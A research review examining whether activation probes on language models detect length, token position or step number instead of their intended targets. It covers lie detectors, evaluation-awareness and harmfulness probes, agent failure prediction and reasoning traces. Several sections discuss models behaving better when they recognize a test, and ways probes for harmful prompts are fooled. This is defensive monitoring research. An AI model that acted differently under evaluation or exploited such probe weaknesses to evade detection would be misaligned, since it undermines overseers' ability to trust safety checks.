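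von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, chose other confounds too. They tested eight existing truth, lie and deception probes on conversations in which a model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the original conversations, the system prompt alone reveals the label, because only the false answers come from such a character. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the same character's prompt. This makes everything before the answer identical, including its length, but the answers themselves can still differ. In one published pair about the Moon landing, the true answer has 23 words and the false one 17, although the model had to reply in one short sentence each time.

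They then built three tests in which truth runs opposite to another property: how likely the model finds the answer, whether it matches a character's beliefs, or whether it follows an instruction. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. In an example from the instruction test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Both have four characters, so answer length is unlikely to make a probe prefer the wrong one.

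## Do probes for harmful or test-like prompts read prompt length?

Some probes use only activations from the prompt, often to detect harmful requests or prompts that test the model. Researchers usually take the positive and negative examples from different sources, such as a benchmark and a log of real conversations, and prompts from these sources often differ in length. They also differ in format, topic and wording, so length is only one of several shortcuts a probe could learn.

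### Benchmark and chat prompts of equal length

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test could behave better during it than after release. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined whether linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detect this ability or something simpler.

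The evaluation prompts came from three benchmarks of multiple-choice and mathematics questions (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K). The deployment prompts were the first messages of real chatbot conversations from ShareGPT. The median length was 248 characters for the evaluation prompts and 113 for the deployment prompts. Length separates the classes better when it varies less within each class. If the log lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each class, length alone would reach an AUROC of 0.76.

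Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat prompts from each bin. This left 1,076 examples per class with closely matching character lengths. The probe read the last token, whose position depends on the number of tokens, so a small difference in position could remain if formulas and answer options use more tokens per character than chat does.

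The next step was to vary context and format separately. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, which produced deployment prompts in benchmark format. For evaluation prompts in free text, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogues. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. A second probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24:

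| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe misclassified nearly all the rewritten chat requests as evaluation. Length can hardly explain these errors, because although the requests were slightly longer than benchmark questions, length did not predict the label in the probe's training data. Formality doesn't explain them either, because the probe labelled almost none of the requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone without a benchmark template.

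Length was a plausible shortcut in the original prompts. Matching removed it from the standard probe's training data but left the differences in format. The experiment doesn't show how much a probe trained on the unmatched prompts would have relied on length, though it may not have been much, since format already separates the two groups almost perfectly.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the ordinary chat requests. The MuTual lines were shorter, so across all four groups the evaluation prompts were now shorter than the deployment prompts. The second probe could have identified the MuTual lines by their length or conversational style, and the rewritten requests by DeepSeek-V3's wording. The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that the probe stops following format when format no longer predicts the label, but not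 that it detects evaluation.

Neither probe labelled any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as evaluation, although both are safety benchmarks built to test models. The study also covers only one model, and two of its four groups are stand-ins. A line of dialogue from MuTual only approximates a casual evaluation, as Devbunova acknowledges, and real users seldom phrase requests as multiple-choice questions.

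### Surface form in the usual test set

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had already compared probes directly with prompt length in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They computed probe directions from differences between mean activations and tested them on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, where each prompt is labelled testing or deployment. Their preferred probe, which averaged its scores over all tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction in the same layer 0.517.

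Length is too weak here to explain the probe's score. If the assumptions behind the previous section's formula hold, a probe that optimally combined length with one independent signal would score about 0.81 among prompts of equal length, down from 0.816 across all prompts.

However, other surface features separate these prompts far better than length does. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) trained a classifier on the words in 400 prompts from the same part of the dataset. It used no activations and reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, while length alone reached 0.595. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" reveal the label. The word classifier learned from labels in this dataset and the probes did not, so its higher score doesn't make it a better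 detector of evaluation awareness. But any direction that responds to question format will do well on these prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues' random direction is also a lenient comparison. They chose the best of 80 layers for their probe by its score on this same dataset, but tested the random direction only in that layer. For four Qwen2.5 models with published scores, Noël made control directions by randomly reversing the labels within the pairs of prompts that define the probe's direction, which removes its meaning, and chose the best layer for these too. Measured as distance from an AUROC of 0.5, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

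The wording of the prompts used to compute a direction also matters. Noël placed identical task texts after 36 combinations of an evaluation notice and a deployment notice, and computed one direction from each combination. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 across the combinations, so the choice of notices determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of evaluation.

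The notices differ slightly in length, which shifts the position of the task text and could add a positional component to the direction. Three of the deployment notices that Noël paired with a 57-word evaluation notice have 58, 63 and 70 words, and the resulting correlations were −0.02, 0.94 and −0.82, respectively. The correlation does not rise or fall steadily with the difference in length, but three cases can't rule out an effect of length.

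Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The two openings they quote, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, have seven words each, so length differences should have had little effect on the direction. In all six models they tested, the direction separated real user prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The test prompts come from different sources and may differ in length, and even a direction learned from equally long texts can respond to length by chance. Still, the result is hard to attribute to a length shortcut learned in training, and easier to attribute to format, which is not held constant across the test prompts.

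### How well length alone detects harmful prompts

Three studies from 2026 tested how well length alone separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, with quite different results. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), the harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and character length separated them with an AUROC of 0.654. Token counts gave almost the same result. The study argues that a probe has to beat a comparison matched for length, and that the usual test with shuffled labels is no substitute. Shuffling can show that a probe has found a real difference between the classes, but that difference may be length.

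Noël also tested a collection of harmful and harmless instructions from earlier research on refusal. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.799, which would look respectable for a probe. Directions computed from activations scored close to 1, so length can't fully explain their performance. By the same formula as before, a probe that scored 0.99 and used length optimally would still score about 0.985 among instructions of equal length. But a direction computed from class means doesn't weight its signals optimally, so it could depend on length more than this calculation allows. As with the evaluation prompts, the words in these instructions also separate the classes, here with an AUROC of 0.993.

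In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that prompt length was much less informative. Their detector inserts a few extra tokens near the start of the prompt and measures how much attention the final token pays to them. Length could affect this measurement because attention weights sum to 1, so a longer prompt may leave less attention for the inserted tokens. But a length-only classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.62, even in settings where a transformation had made the prompts five times longer. The detector scored between 0.957 and 0.982 on held-out prompts across five models. This is good evidence that length does not drive the detector, but the detector uses attention weights rather than residual-stream activations, so the result only partly applies to ordinary activation probes.

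Other differences between sources can be just as misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes on harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark, and then on two collections that were both harmless:

| Comparison | Early-layer probe, AUROC | Middle-layer probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless, same benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| One harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |

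The early-layer probe distinguished the two harmless collections better than it distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. The middle-layer probe detected harm well, but it also responded to the source of the text. A threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. Length may be part of the difference between the collections, but the comparison does not separate it from topic or style.

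The direct evidence on harmfulness probes is therefore limited. Length can be a useful cue in some collections and is nearly useless in others. Where detector scores are available for the same prompts, they are well above the scores for length, so these detectors are unlikely to rely only on length. These results don't show how much length contributes to an ordinary activation probe. Measuring that would require comparing harmful and harmless prompts of equal length, as *Grounding Probes* did for hallucinated and faithful answers.

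### Phrasing, trigger words and added instructions

Two studies of malicious prompts have some relevance here because they controlled the length of something, though neither isolated prompt length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. These counts also contain information about length, since a text's word counts add up to its total number of words.

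Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of the harmful prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". They also had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless versions. A probe that detected harm should flag neither. The percentages of harmless prompts that the probes flagged as malicious were:

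| Model | AdvBench, same structure | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, same structure | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes responded to something other than harmful meaning. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the errors to the phrasing of instructions, but length could also explain them. The harmless versions in the first and third columns were as long as the harmful originals, so a probe that responded to length would have flagged them too. Paraphrasing can change length along with phrasing, so the experiment would need paraphrases of the same length to separate the two explanations.

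Another test used harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, which suggests that they also respond to individual trigger words. This test did not hold length constant either.

In one check by Wang and colleagues, probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts, which is an indirect reason to doubt that length was necessary for high accuracy. Their models use rotary embeddings, which add no position to the input, so if the vectors came from before any attention step, each one depended only on the last token. The probe could then detect whether a prompt ended in a question mark, for instance, but not how long it was. This argument fails if the vectors came from after the first attention step.

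*Prompted to Discriminate*, which improved probes by appending an instruction to each prompt, controlled the instruction's length to find out which part of it helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the AUROC by 3.8 points on average, and asking it to classify the input as A or B, without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6. Appending an unrelated fact about the ocean lowered it by 0.1. On this model, the benefit therefore came from the request to classify and not simply from the additional text.

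None of this makes the prompts equal in length. Adding the 29-token malicious-or-benign instruction to prompts of 20 and 26 tokens moves the read positions to 49 and 55, which are still six tokens apart. One version of the instruction used length as the criterion for classification. It lowered the AUROC by 1.6 points on Llama and raised it by 3.1 points on Gemma, so the results don't consistently indicate whether the probes used length.

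The evaluation method partly guards against a length confound. The researchers tested each probe on malicious prompts from a dataset held out of training, and ranked them against a fixed pool of harmless prompts. Without any added instruction, the Llama probe scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on the nine malicious datasets. These scores make it less likely that the probe relies on a length cue specific to one dataset, but it could still rely on one that all the datasets share.

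### Removing turn count from a classifier

In conversations, length can also mean the number of turns. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict whether a series of messages would eventually persuade a model to give a harmful answer. All 7,525 conversations were adversarial, so the task was to separate successful attempts from failed ones, not harmful conversations from harmless ones.

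Ozmen and Majumdar built their classifiers on the text of the messages rather than a model's internal activations. They turned each message into a vector, either from weighted word counts or with a separate text-embedding model, and treated the conversation as a path from one vector to the next. They described the path by features such as its total length, its net displacement and how far it looped back through regions it had already visited. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 both with and without the number of turns as an additional feature.

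The reason is that a successful conversation stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one continued to the limit of eight. With two messages per turn, eight turns produce 16 vectors with 15 steps between them, while an average success has between five and six steps. If all steps were equally long, the path of a failed conversation would be almost three times as long. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed turn count, path length replaced it as the most important feature.

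This experiment did not test an activation probe, but the same could happen with one, because information about length can remain in other directions after a researcher deletes one direction.

Ozmen and Majumdar next compared only the first six turns of each conversation, which left 2,926 conversations. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the vector type and classifier. This suggests that turn count produced most of the original performance and that a weaker signal remained.

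The restriction also changed which conversations were compared. Nearly all the failures remained but only about 12% of the successes, which reduced the share of successes from 69.6% to 21.9%. The remaining successes were the slow ones, which may be harder to distinguish from failures for reasons unrelated to length. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because a conversation that succeeded on the sixth turn still contains the harmful answer after the cut, while a failed one does not. Part of the remaining signal could come from that answer.

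## Do probes for task state read the step number?

Some probes track the state of a longer task, such as whether a user has supplied enough information yet or whether a run is likely to fail. Many of these properties change in one direction over time. For example, a conversation may begin with information missing and end with a complete request, while step number, token position and text length all increase. A probe could score well by separating early steps from late ones, without detecting the intended property.

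### A label defined by the step number

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents often write a plan near the start. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied how long such a plan keeps affecting the model's activations. They ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household with tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Before the agent's second action, they prompted it to write a step-by-step plan.

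They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan, and compared the two versions at each step. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its next action, they computed

contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

where h₁ is the activation with the plan and h₂ the activation without it. The cosine ignores the length of both vectors, so a difference in activation norm alone cannot produce a contrast. Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

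One of their probes was a linear classifier that distinguished early steps from late ones. The early examples came from the second action after the plan, and the late ones from the fourth action onwards. At layer 8, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000.

This score is no evidence about the plan, because the step number alone defines the label. A rule that counted the agent's actions would also score 1.000. The activations contained enough information for such a rule, since a linear regression on the same layer predicted the step number with an R² of 0.998. Every step adds an action and an observation to the prompt, so token position, text length and the number of earlier turns rise together. The R² doesn't show which of them the regression used.

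Within a single step, the score at layer 8 dropped to 0.588. All examples from one step have the same early-or-late label, so Mehta and Datta must have used a different label here, perhaps high or low contrast, but they do not explain how they computed the score. The drop suggests that little signal remained at that layer once the step was fixed.

### Predicting the plan's effect on unseen tasks

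The main test in *Plans Fade Fast* is stricter. Mehta and Datta trained a probe to predict the contrast itself from the layer-32 activation, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. They used 1,360 steps from 80 tasks. In each of five rounds, they trained the probe on 64 tasks and tested it on the other 16. Their baseline received only the step number and its square.

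On unseen tasks, the probe reached an R² of 0.847, compared with 0.575 for the baseline. The partial R², which is the share of the baseline's unexplained variation that the probe explains, was 0.566. The probe therefore predicted much that the baseline could not, even though a strong confound was present: the step number was still easy to decode at layer 32, with an R² of 0.978.

However, the baseline may have been too rigid, because the contrast drops steeply at first and a quadratic curve fits such a drop poorly. Suppose the contrast depended only on the step and took the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/17 (tasks in the data average 17 steps). A quadratic baseline would then reach an R² of only 0.80, while a separate average for each step would reach 1. Some of the probe's advantage could therefore come from following the shape of the decline more closely.

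The baseline also doesn't account for differences in length at the same step. Observations vary in length, so the fifth action may come at token 800 in one task and token 1,500 in another. Length could also affect the contrast directly, because removing the plan moves every later token to an earlier position, and a longer plan causes a larger shift. Mehta and Datta acknowledge this and suggest replacing the plan with filler of the same length, but they did not do this.

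They also chose layer 32 using all 80 tasks, which may have raised the probe's score slightly. The probe did better than the baseline on five of the six task types, and the exception had only five tasks. In an exploratory run with another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time instead of shrinking, so a rule that links late steps to low contrast would fail there.

### Failing runs and difficult tasks

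A probe that could predict early whether an agent will fail would save computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) examines whether such predictions reflect the run itself or only the difficulty of its task.

They illustrate the problem with two software tasks from the Django project. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9 reaches an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt at that task has the same score.

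Linear probes were trained to predict failure in recorded runs of two models, each of which had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes read activations at four layers, at the last token written after one, three, five and ten turns. They were compared with a baseline that used three features: token position, its logarithm and the number of turns. All runs in a comparison had completed the same number of turns, so only token position could affect how the baseline ranked them.

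On the first model, Laguna-XS.2, the baseline beat the best probe in every comparison across tasks. Its lead in AUROC was 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task, the baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503 and the probes averaged 0.513, with no probe result reliably different from chance. On the second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the probes averaged 0.509 within tasks, and only one setting, at 0.551, differed reliably from chance.

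Length probably predicts failure here because it helps identify the task. After one turn, much of the text is the task description, which is the same for all ten attempts. If harder tasks have longer descriptions, token position can rank tasks by difficulty but is of little use for ranking attempts at the same task.

The activations encoded length with an R² of up to 0.98, so both conditions for a confound held. But the probes scored lower than predictions from length alone, so they evidently didn't fully use this information. They had to find the signal among 2,048 coordinates, which is harder than fitting three features.

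Matching failed and successful runs for length would still let a probe recognize the task in other ways. For instance, it could identify the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and some repositories may have harder tasks than others. Comparing attempts at the same task holds description length, repository and difficulty constant.

With 142 tasks that had both failures and successes, the experiment on Laguna-XS.2 could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. Signs of failure may also appear later. In a separate collection of 63,657 agent runs, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on the visible text and actions rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. All these runs lasted at least ten turns, so the increase wasn't due to short runs dropping out.

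### Checkpoints that reveal the final length

Researchers can also introduce length as a confound by choosing when to read a run. If they read every run a quarter of the way through, a run read at turn 10 will have 40 turns in total, and one read at turn 20 will have 80. The number of turns so far then determines the final length, which nobody would know while the agent was still working.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect with Automata, a method that predicts failure from an agent's sequence of actions. Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% point of a run and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of history. Final length alone gave 0.614, so the leaked length probably accounts for much of the difference. An activation probe could use the same leak, since token position and step number are often easy to decode from activations.

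### When a user has said enough

In a conversation, the step number is the number of turns so far. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time, in random order. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems, writing short Python programs and writing sentences that describe data. The benchmark has 1,661 labelled turn-states, each consisting of the conversation up to one user message. A turn-state is labelled "underspecified" until the user has revealed every necessary detail.

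This construction ties the label closely to position. To weaken the link, the researchers made 21% of the conversations complete early, with more messages to follow. Relative position (the turn number divided by the total number of turns) still predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.934. Linear probes on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters reached 0.925 to 0.935.

The probes can't read relative position directly, because the conversation so far doesn't determine how many turns will follow. Suppose a user asks how much Maya earned last week, then gives her hourly wage, then her hours. If the task requires nothing else, the request is complete at turn 3 and the relative position is 3/3, or 1. In another version, the user goes on to mention a bonus, a tax rate and a deduction, so the relative position at turn 3 is 3/6, or 0.5. The text up to turn 3 is identical in both versions.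 In a model with a causal mask, the activations are identical too, so any probe gives the same output for both.

However, a probe can read how many turns have passed. Kamiński and colleagues therefore held the turn number constant by scoring the probes separately at turns 2, 3 and 4. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 across turns and models. The turn number thus contributed to the original scores, but a substantial signal remained without it.

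Conversations at the same turn still differ in relative position because their total lengths differ. Here too, relative position scored within 0.02 of the probes. A classifier given the turn number, total number of turns, task type and context length scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher than the probes. One explanation is that the models estimate the size of the task from its content, much as they estimate the length of their own answers. Given Maya's wage but not her hours, a model can infer that something is still missing. That inference is close to what the probe should detect, so removing everything related to relative position could remove part of the intended signal.

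Probes could also be using the wording of the user's messages. Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted word counts from those messages, with no activations. It scored 0.91 over all turn-states and 0.79 at fixed turns, where the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, depending on the model. The words may reveal the type of task, for example, and programming tasks may need more details than mathematics problems. The probes may not use the same words as the classifier, but their performance is no evidence that the activations contain more than the wording does.

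Probes trained on single questions have no turn number to learn from. They distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well, with average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 within their own datasets. On the conversations, the same probes scored only 0.20 to 0.55 at middle and late layers in three of the four models. The probes trained on conversations must therefore use a different signal, which could include the turn number, the wording or a different representation of missing information. Removing the models' own replies from the conversations raised the best score of a single-question probe on Granite-4.1-8B from 0.789 to 0.829.

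The researchers also used the conversation probes to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question. Information was missing at 74% to 88% of the turns the probes chose, compared with 54% to 58% of random turns. In all four models, a rule that kept asking until the user had no details left produced more correct results than the probe. That rule requires knowing the length of the user's script, which an assistant in real use would not know.

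### Reasoning operations throughout a trace

Many models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations show what kind of operation a model is performing in such a trace. They distinguished eight operations, including extracting facts from the problem, recalling a formula, doing arithmetic and stating the final answer. GPT-5 divided the traces into spans and labelled each one with an operation. In a sample of 84 spans, its label matched the human annotators' majority label 76% of the time.

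Some operations have a typical place. A model usually extracts facts near the beginning and gives its final answer at the end. To measure how much position reveals, Jeong and colleagues divided each trace into 50 equal intervals and described each span by the intervals it covered. They trained a logistic regression on this description alone, and another on the words in the span. The table gives the AUROC for recognizing one operation among all others, averaged over the eight operations:

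| Model | Position alone | Words alone | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probes did better than the position classifier on all three models, even though the classifier had information that the probes lacked. Its intervals depend on the total length of the trace, which is not yet determined when the model writes a span in the middle. They also reflect each span's length relative to the trace.

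For Qwen3-8B, the researchers also sorted the test spans into five groups by the relative position of their first token. The probe, without retraining, scored 0.973 in the first fifth of the trace and 0.930, 0.947, 0.916 and 0.927 in the next four. These scores are about as high as its overall score of 0.937, so relative position explains little of its performance.

However, the earlier formula for two independent signals gives a score of about 0.92 among spans at the same position, even for a probe that makes the best use of position. This estimate is rough because each figure is an average over eight operations.

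In the comparison by fifths, some operations were too rare in parts of the trace to be scored there, so the scores cover seven operations in the first fifth and five in each of the others. Distinguishing five operations may be easier than distinguishing eight. The comparison also controls only for relative position. The middle might be token 300 in one trace and token 3,000 in another, and long traces may contain more of certain operations, such as algebra.

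The activation norm is unlikely to matter, because Jeong and colleagues applied unit normalization before training. However, the probes in the table average activations over a span, and normalizing after averaging can make the number of tokens easier to detect. If arithmetic spans were shorter than others, the probe might score higher for that reason. Probes that use only the middle token of each span avoid this effect, and on Qwen3-8B they still scored between 0.875 and 0.995 on the eight operations.

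### Progress through a reasoning trace

Position can also be the probe's target. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) wanted to show users how far a model had got with its reasoning. They divided each trace into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The label of token k in a trace of m tokens depends only on k/m, so relative position is not a confound here. It is unclear whether a successful probe detects progress in the argument or combines the token position with a typical trace length.

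With activations from a middle layer, the probes were correct 30.7% of the time on DeepScaleR-1.5B, 30.1% on Qwen3-0.6B and 35.9% on Qwen3-4B. Guessing at random among ten parts would give 10%, but that is a weak baseline because token position alone can do far better. Suppose half the traces have 4,000 tokens and half have 8,000. Any token after position 4,000 must belong to a long trace, so its position determines the correct part. Before position 4,000, a predictor that assumes one of the two lengths is right about half the time, and more often at the very start. Overall, it labels 70% of the tokens correctly without any information about content.

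Real traces vary more in length, so position alone would help less. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared probes with token-position baselines on other traces and by a different measure, the average error in percentage points. Their baselines divide the current position by an expected length. The table compares the middle-layer probe with the baseline that uses the average trace length for each benchmark:

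| Traces | Probe | Position and average length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, up to 16,000 tokens | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, longer | 15.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer | 13.7 | 36.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, longer | 33.5 | 31.7 |

On the shorter traces of Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was only slightly better than the baseline. On the longer traces, both Qwen probes clearly beat the baseline, but it is a poor standard there. If the average trace has 5,000 tokens, the baseline predicts 100% progress for everything after token 5,000 of a 20,000-token trace. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 25 points if the measurements were evenly spread, which is lower than three of the eight figures in the table. A fairer baseline would use a length typical of long traces. There were also only 30 to 40 long traces per model.

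The Qwen probes' errors of 13.7 and 15.2 points are still well below 25, so some of what they learned carried over to traces longer than any they had trained on, which was not true of the DeepScaleR probe. In the original ten-part test, accuracy was also lower on long traces for all three models, at 13.1% for DeepScaleR, 25.2% for Qwen3-0.6B and 21.2% for Qwen3-4B. Relying on token position would cause such a drop, because token 8,000 is 80% of the way through a 10,000-token trace but only 25% of the way through a 32,000-token one. A probe that relied on content could also fail if long traces contain kinds of reasoning that shorter ones lack.

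Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues generated eight continuations from each of 3,000 partial traces per model to see how much random sampling limits such predictions. The progress implied by one continuation differed from the average of the eight by 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. The probes' errors were several times larger, so chance differences in remaining length explain only part of them.

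### Early signs of a correct answer

Researchers also use reasoning traces to predict whether the final answer will be correct. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. He averaged the activations of the last four tokens at fixed points in the trace, from token 4 to token 512, and trained a linear probe at each point. After only four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84.

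The baselines used prefix length and next-token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next. Together they reached at most 0.59, at token 8, where the probe scored more than 0.21 higher. At token 32 the gap was 0.39.

This is weak evidence against a length confound because the baseline hardly tests for one. If a probe reads every trace after eight tokens, the prefix length is always eight, so neither the baseline nor the probe can use it to separate correct from incorrect answers. The length of the question may still differ, which shifts the token position at which the probe reads.

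The probe could also be using an estimate of the finished solution's length, which activations often contain. Generation stopped after 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached that limit. A model that runs out of tokens may never state its answer, so correctness probably depends partly on length. David also restricted the analysis to long solutions, and the early AUROC stayed above 0.84. Total length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although some solutions in that group finished within the limit and others may not have.

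Difficulty is a larger concern. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a rule based only on whether a problem is easy or hard would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. When David scored the probe within each group, it reached 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones after four tokens, and 0.84 and 0.76 after 32, so the probe detects more than the division into easy and hard.

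Problems within a group still differ in difficulty, and the model answered each one only once, so the experiment can't show whether the probe detects a promising attempt or just a problem that suits the model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bulut in which similar predictions fell to near chance among attempts at the same problem. Bulut did find a modest signal at later positions after training a probe on differences from each problem's average.

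### How much signal remains

The studies use different measures and hold different things constant, so only a rough comparison is possible:

| Property | Probe | Position or length baseline | Probe after a stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a plan | R² 0.847 | R² 0.575 | partial R² 0.566 beyond the step number |
| Agent failure, Laguna-XS.2 | below the baseline across tasks | above the probe across tasks | AUROC 0.513 within tasks |
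| Missing information | AUROC 0.925–0.935 | AUROC 0.934 | AUROC 0.76–0.86 at fixed turns |
| Reasoning operation, Qwen3-8B | AUROC 0.937 | AUROC 0.718 | AUROC 0.916–0.973 within fifths of the trace |
| Progress, shorter Qwen3-0.6B traces | error 21.1 points | error 23.7 points | none, since position is the target |
| Correct answer, after 4 tokens | AUROC 0.84 | at most 0.59, including entropy | AUROC 0.72–0.77 within difficulty groups |

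Much of the variation comes from how the labels relate to time. A model can do arithmetic or recall a formula at many points in a trace, so fixing the position leaves plenty of examples of each operation and hardly changes the score. A request usually goes from incomplete to complete only once, so the turn number helps predict the label, and holding it constant lowers the probe's score more. Failure applies to a whole run, and the important comparison is between attempts at the same task, where almost none of the early signal remained.

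Comparing the probes with text baselines changes the ranking of these results. At fixed turns, the missing-information probes still scored respectably but did no better than a word-based classifier. The reasoning-operation probes beat the best word-based classifier by 0.04 to 0.10. They also scored 0.919 for Qwen3-8B on spans containing words typical of a different operation, so they are less likely to depend on a few characteristic words.

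## How can length and position be equalized in the data?

Researchers can equalize length before training a probe by selecting or editing the texts. This can remove a shortcut, but it can also remove part of the property that the probe should detect, so whether to do it depends on why the classes differ in length.

### Why the classes differ in length

Sometimes two classes differ in length only because of how the dataset was assembled. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, wanted to separate reasoning tasks from factual recall. The first version of the dataset took reasoning tasks from MATH-500, which contains competition problems, and recall tasks from PopQA, which contains short factual questions. Prompt length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994. Recall questions can be long and reasoning problems can be short, so matching these prompts for length removes the shortcut while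 preserving the distinction between reasoning and recall.

In other datasets, the probed property itself affects length. For example, a model that is unsure may try several approaches and so write more. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) sorted each question's responses into five groups, from shortest to longest. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, reasoning models were more often correct in their shorter responses. The question's difficulty can't explain this, because the responses compared answer the same question, but the model's uncertainty during a particular attempt might explain it.

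Length and the probed property can also share a cause. Hard problems lead to longer answers and more errors, so length can predict errors even if it is unrelated to correctness among answers to the same problem. Comparing attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant, whereas matching for length controls for difficulty only to the extent that difficulty affects length, which varies by model. In *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark in which models match maps to street-level photographs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer reasoning traces for harder items, while two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote traces of nearly constant length. For the fine-tuned models, matching for length would barely control for difficulty.

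### Over-adjustment

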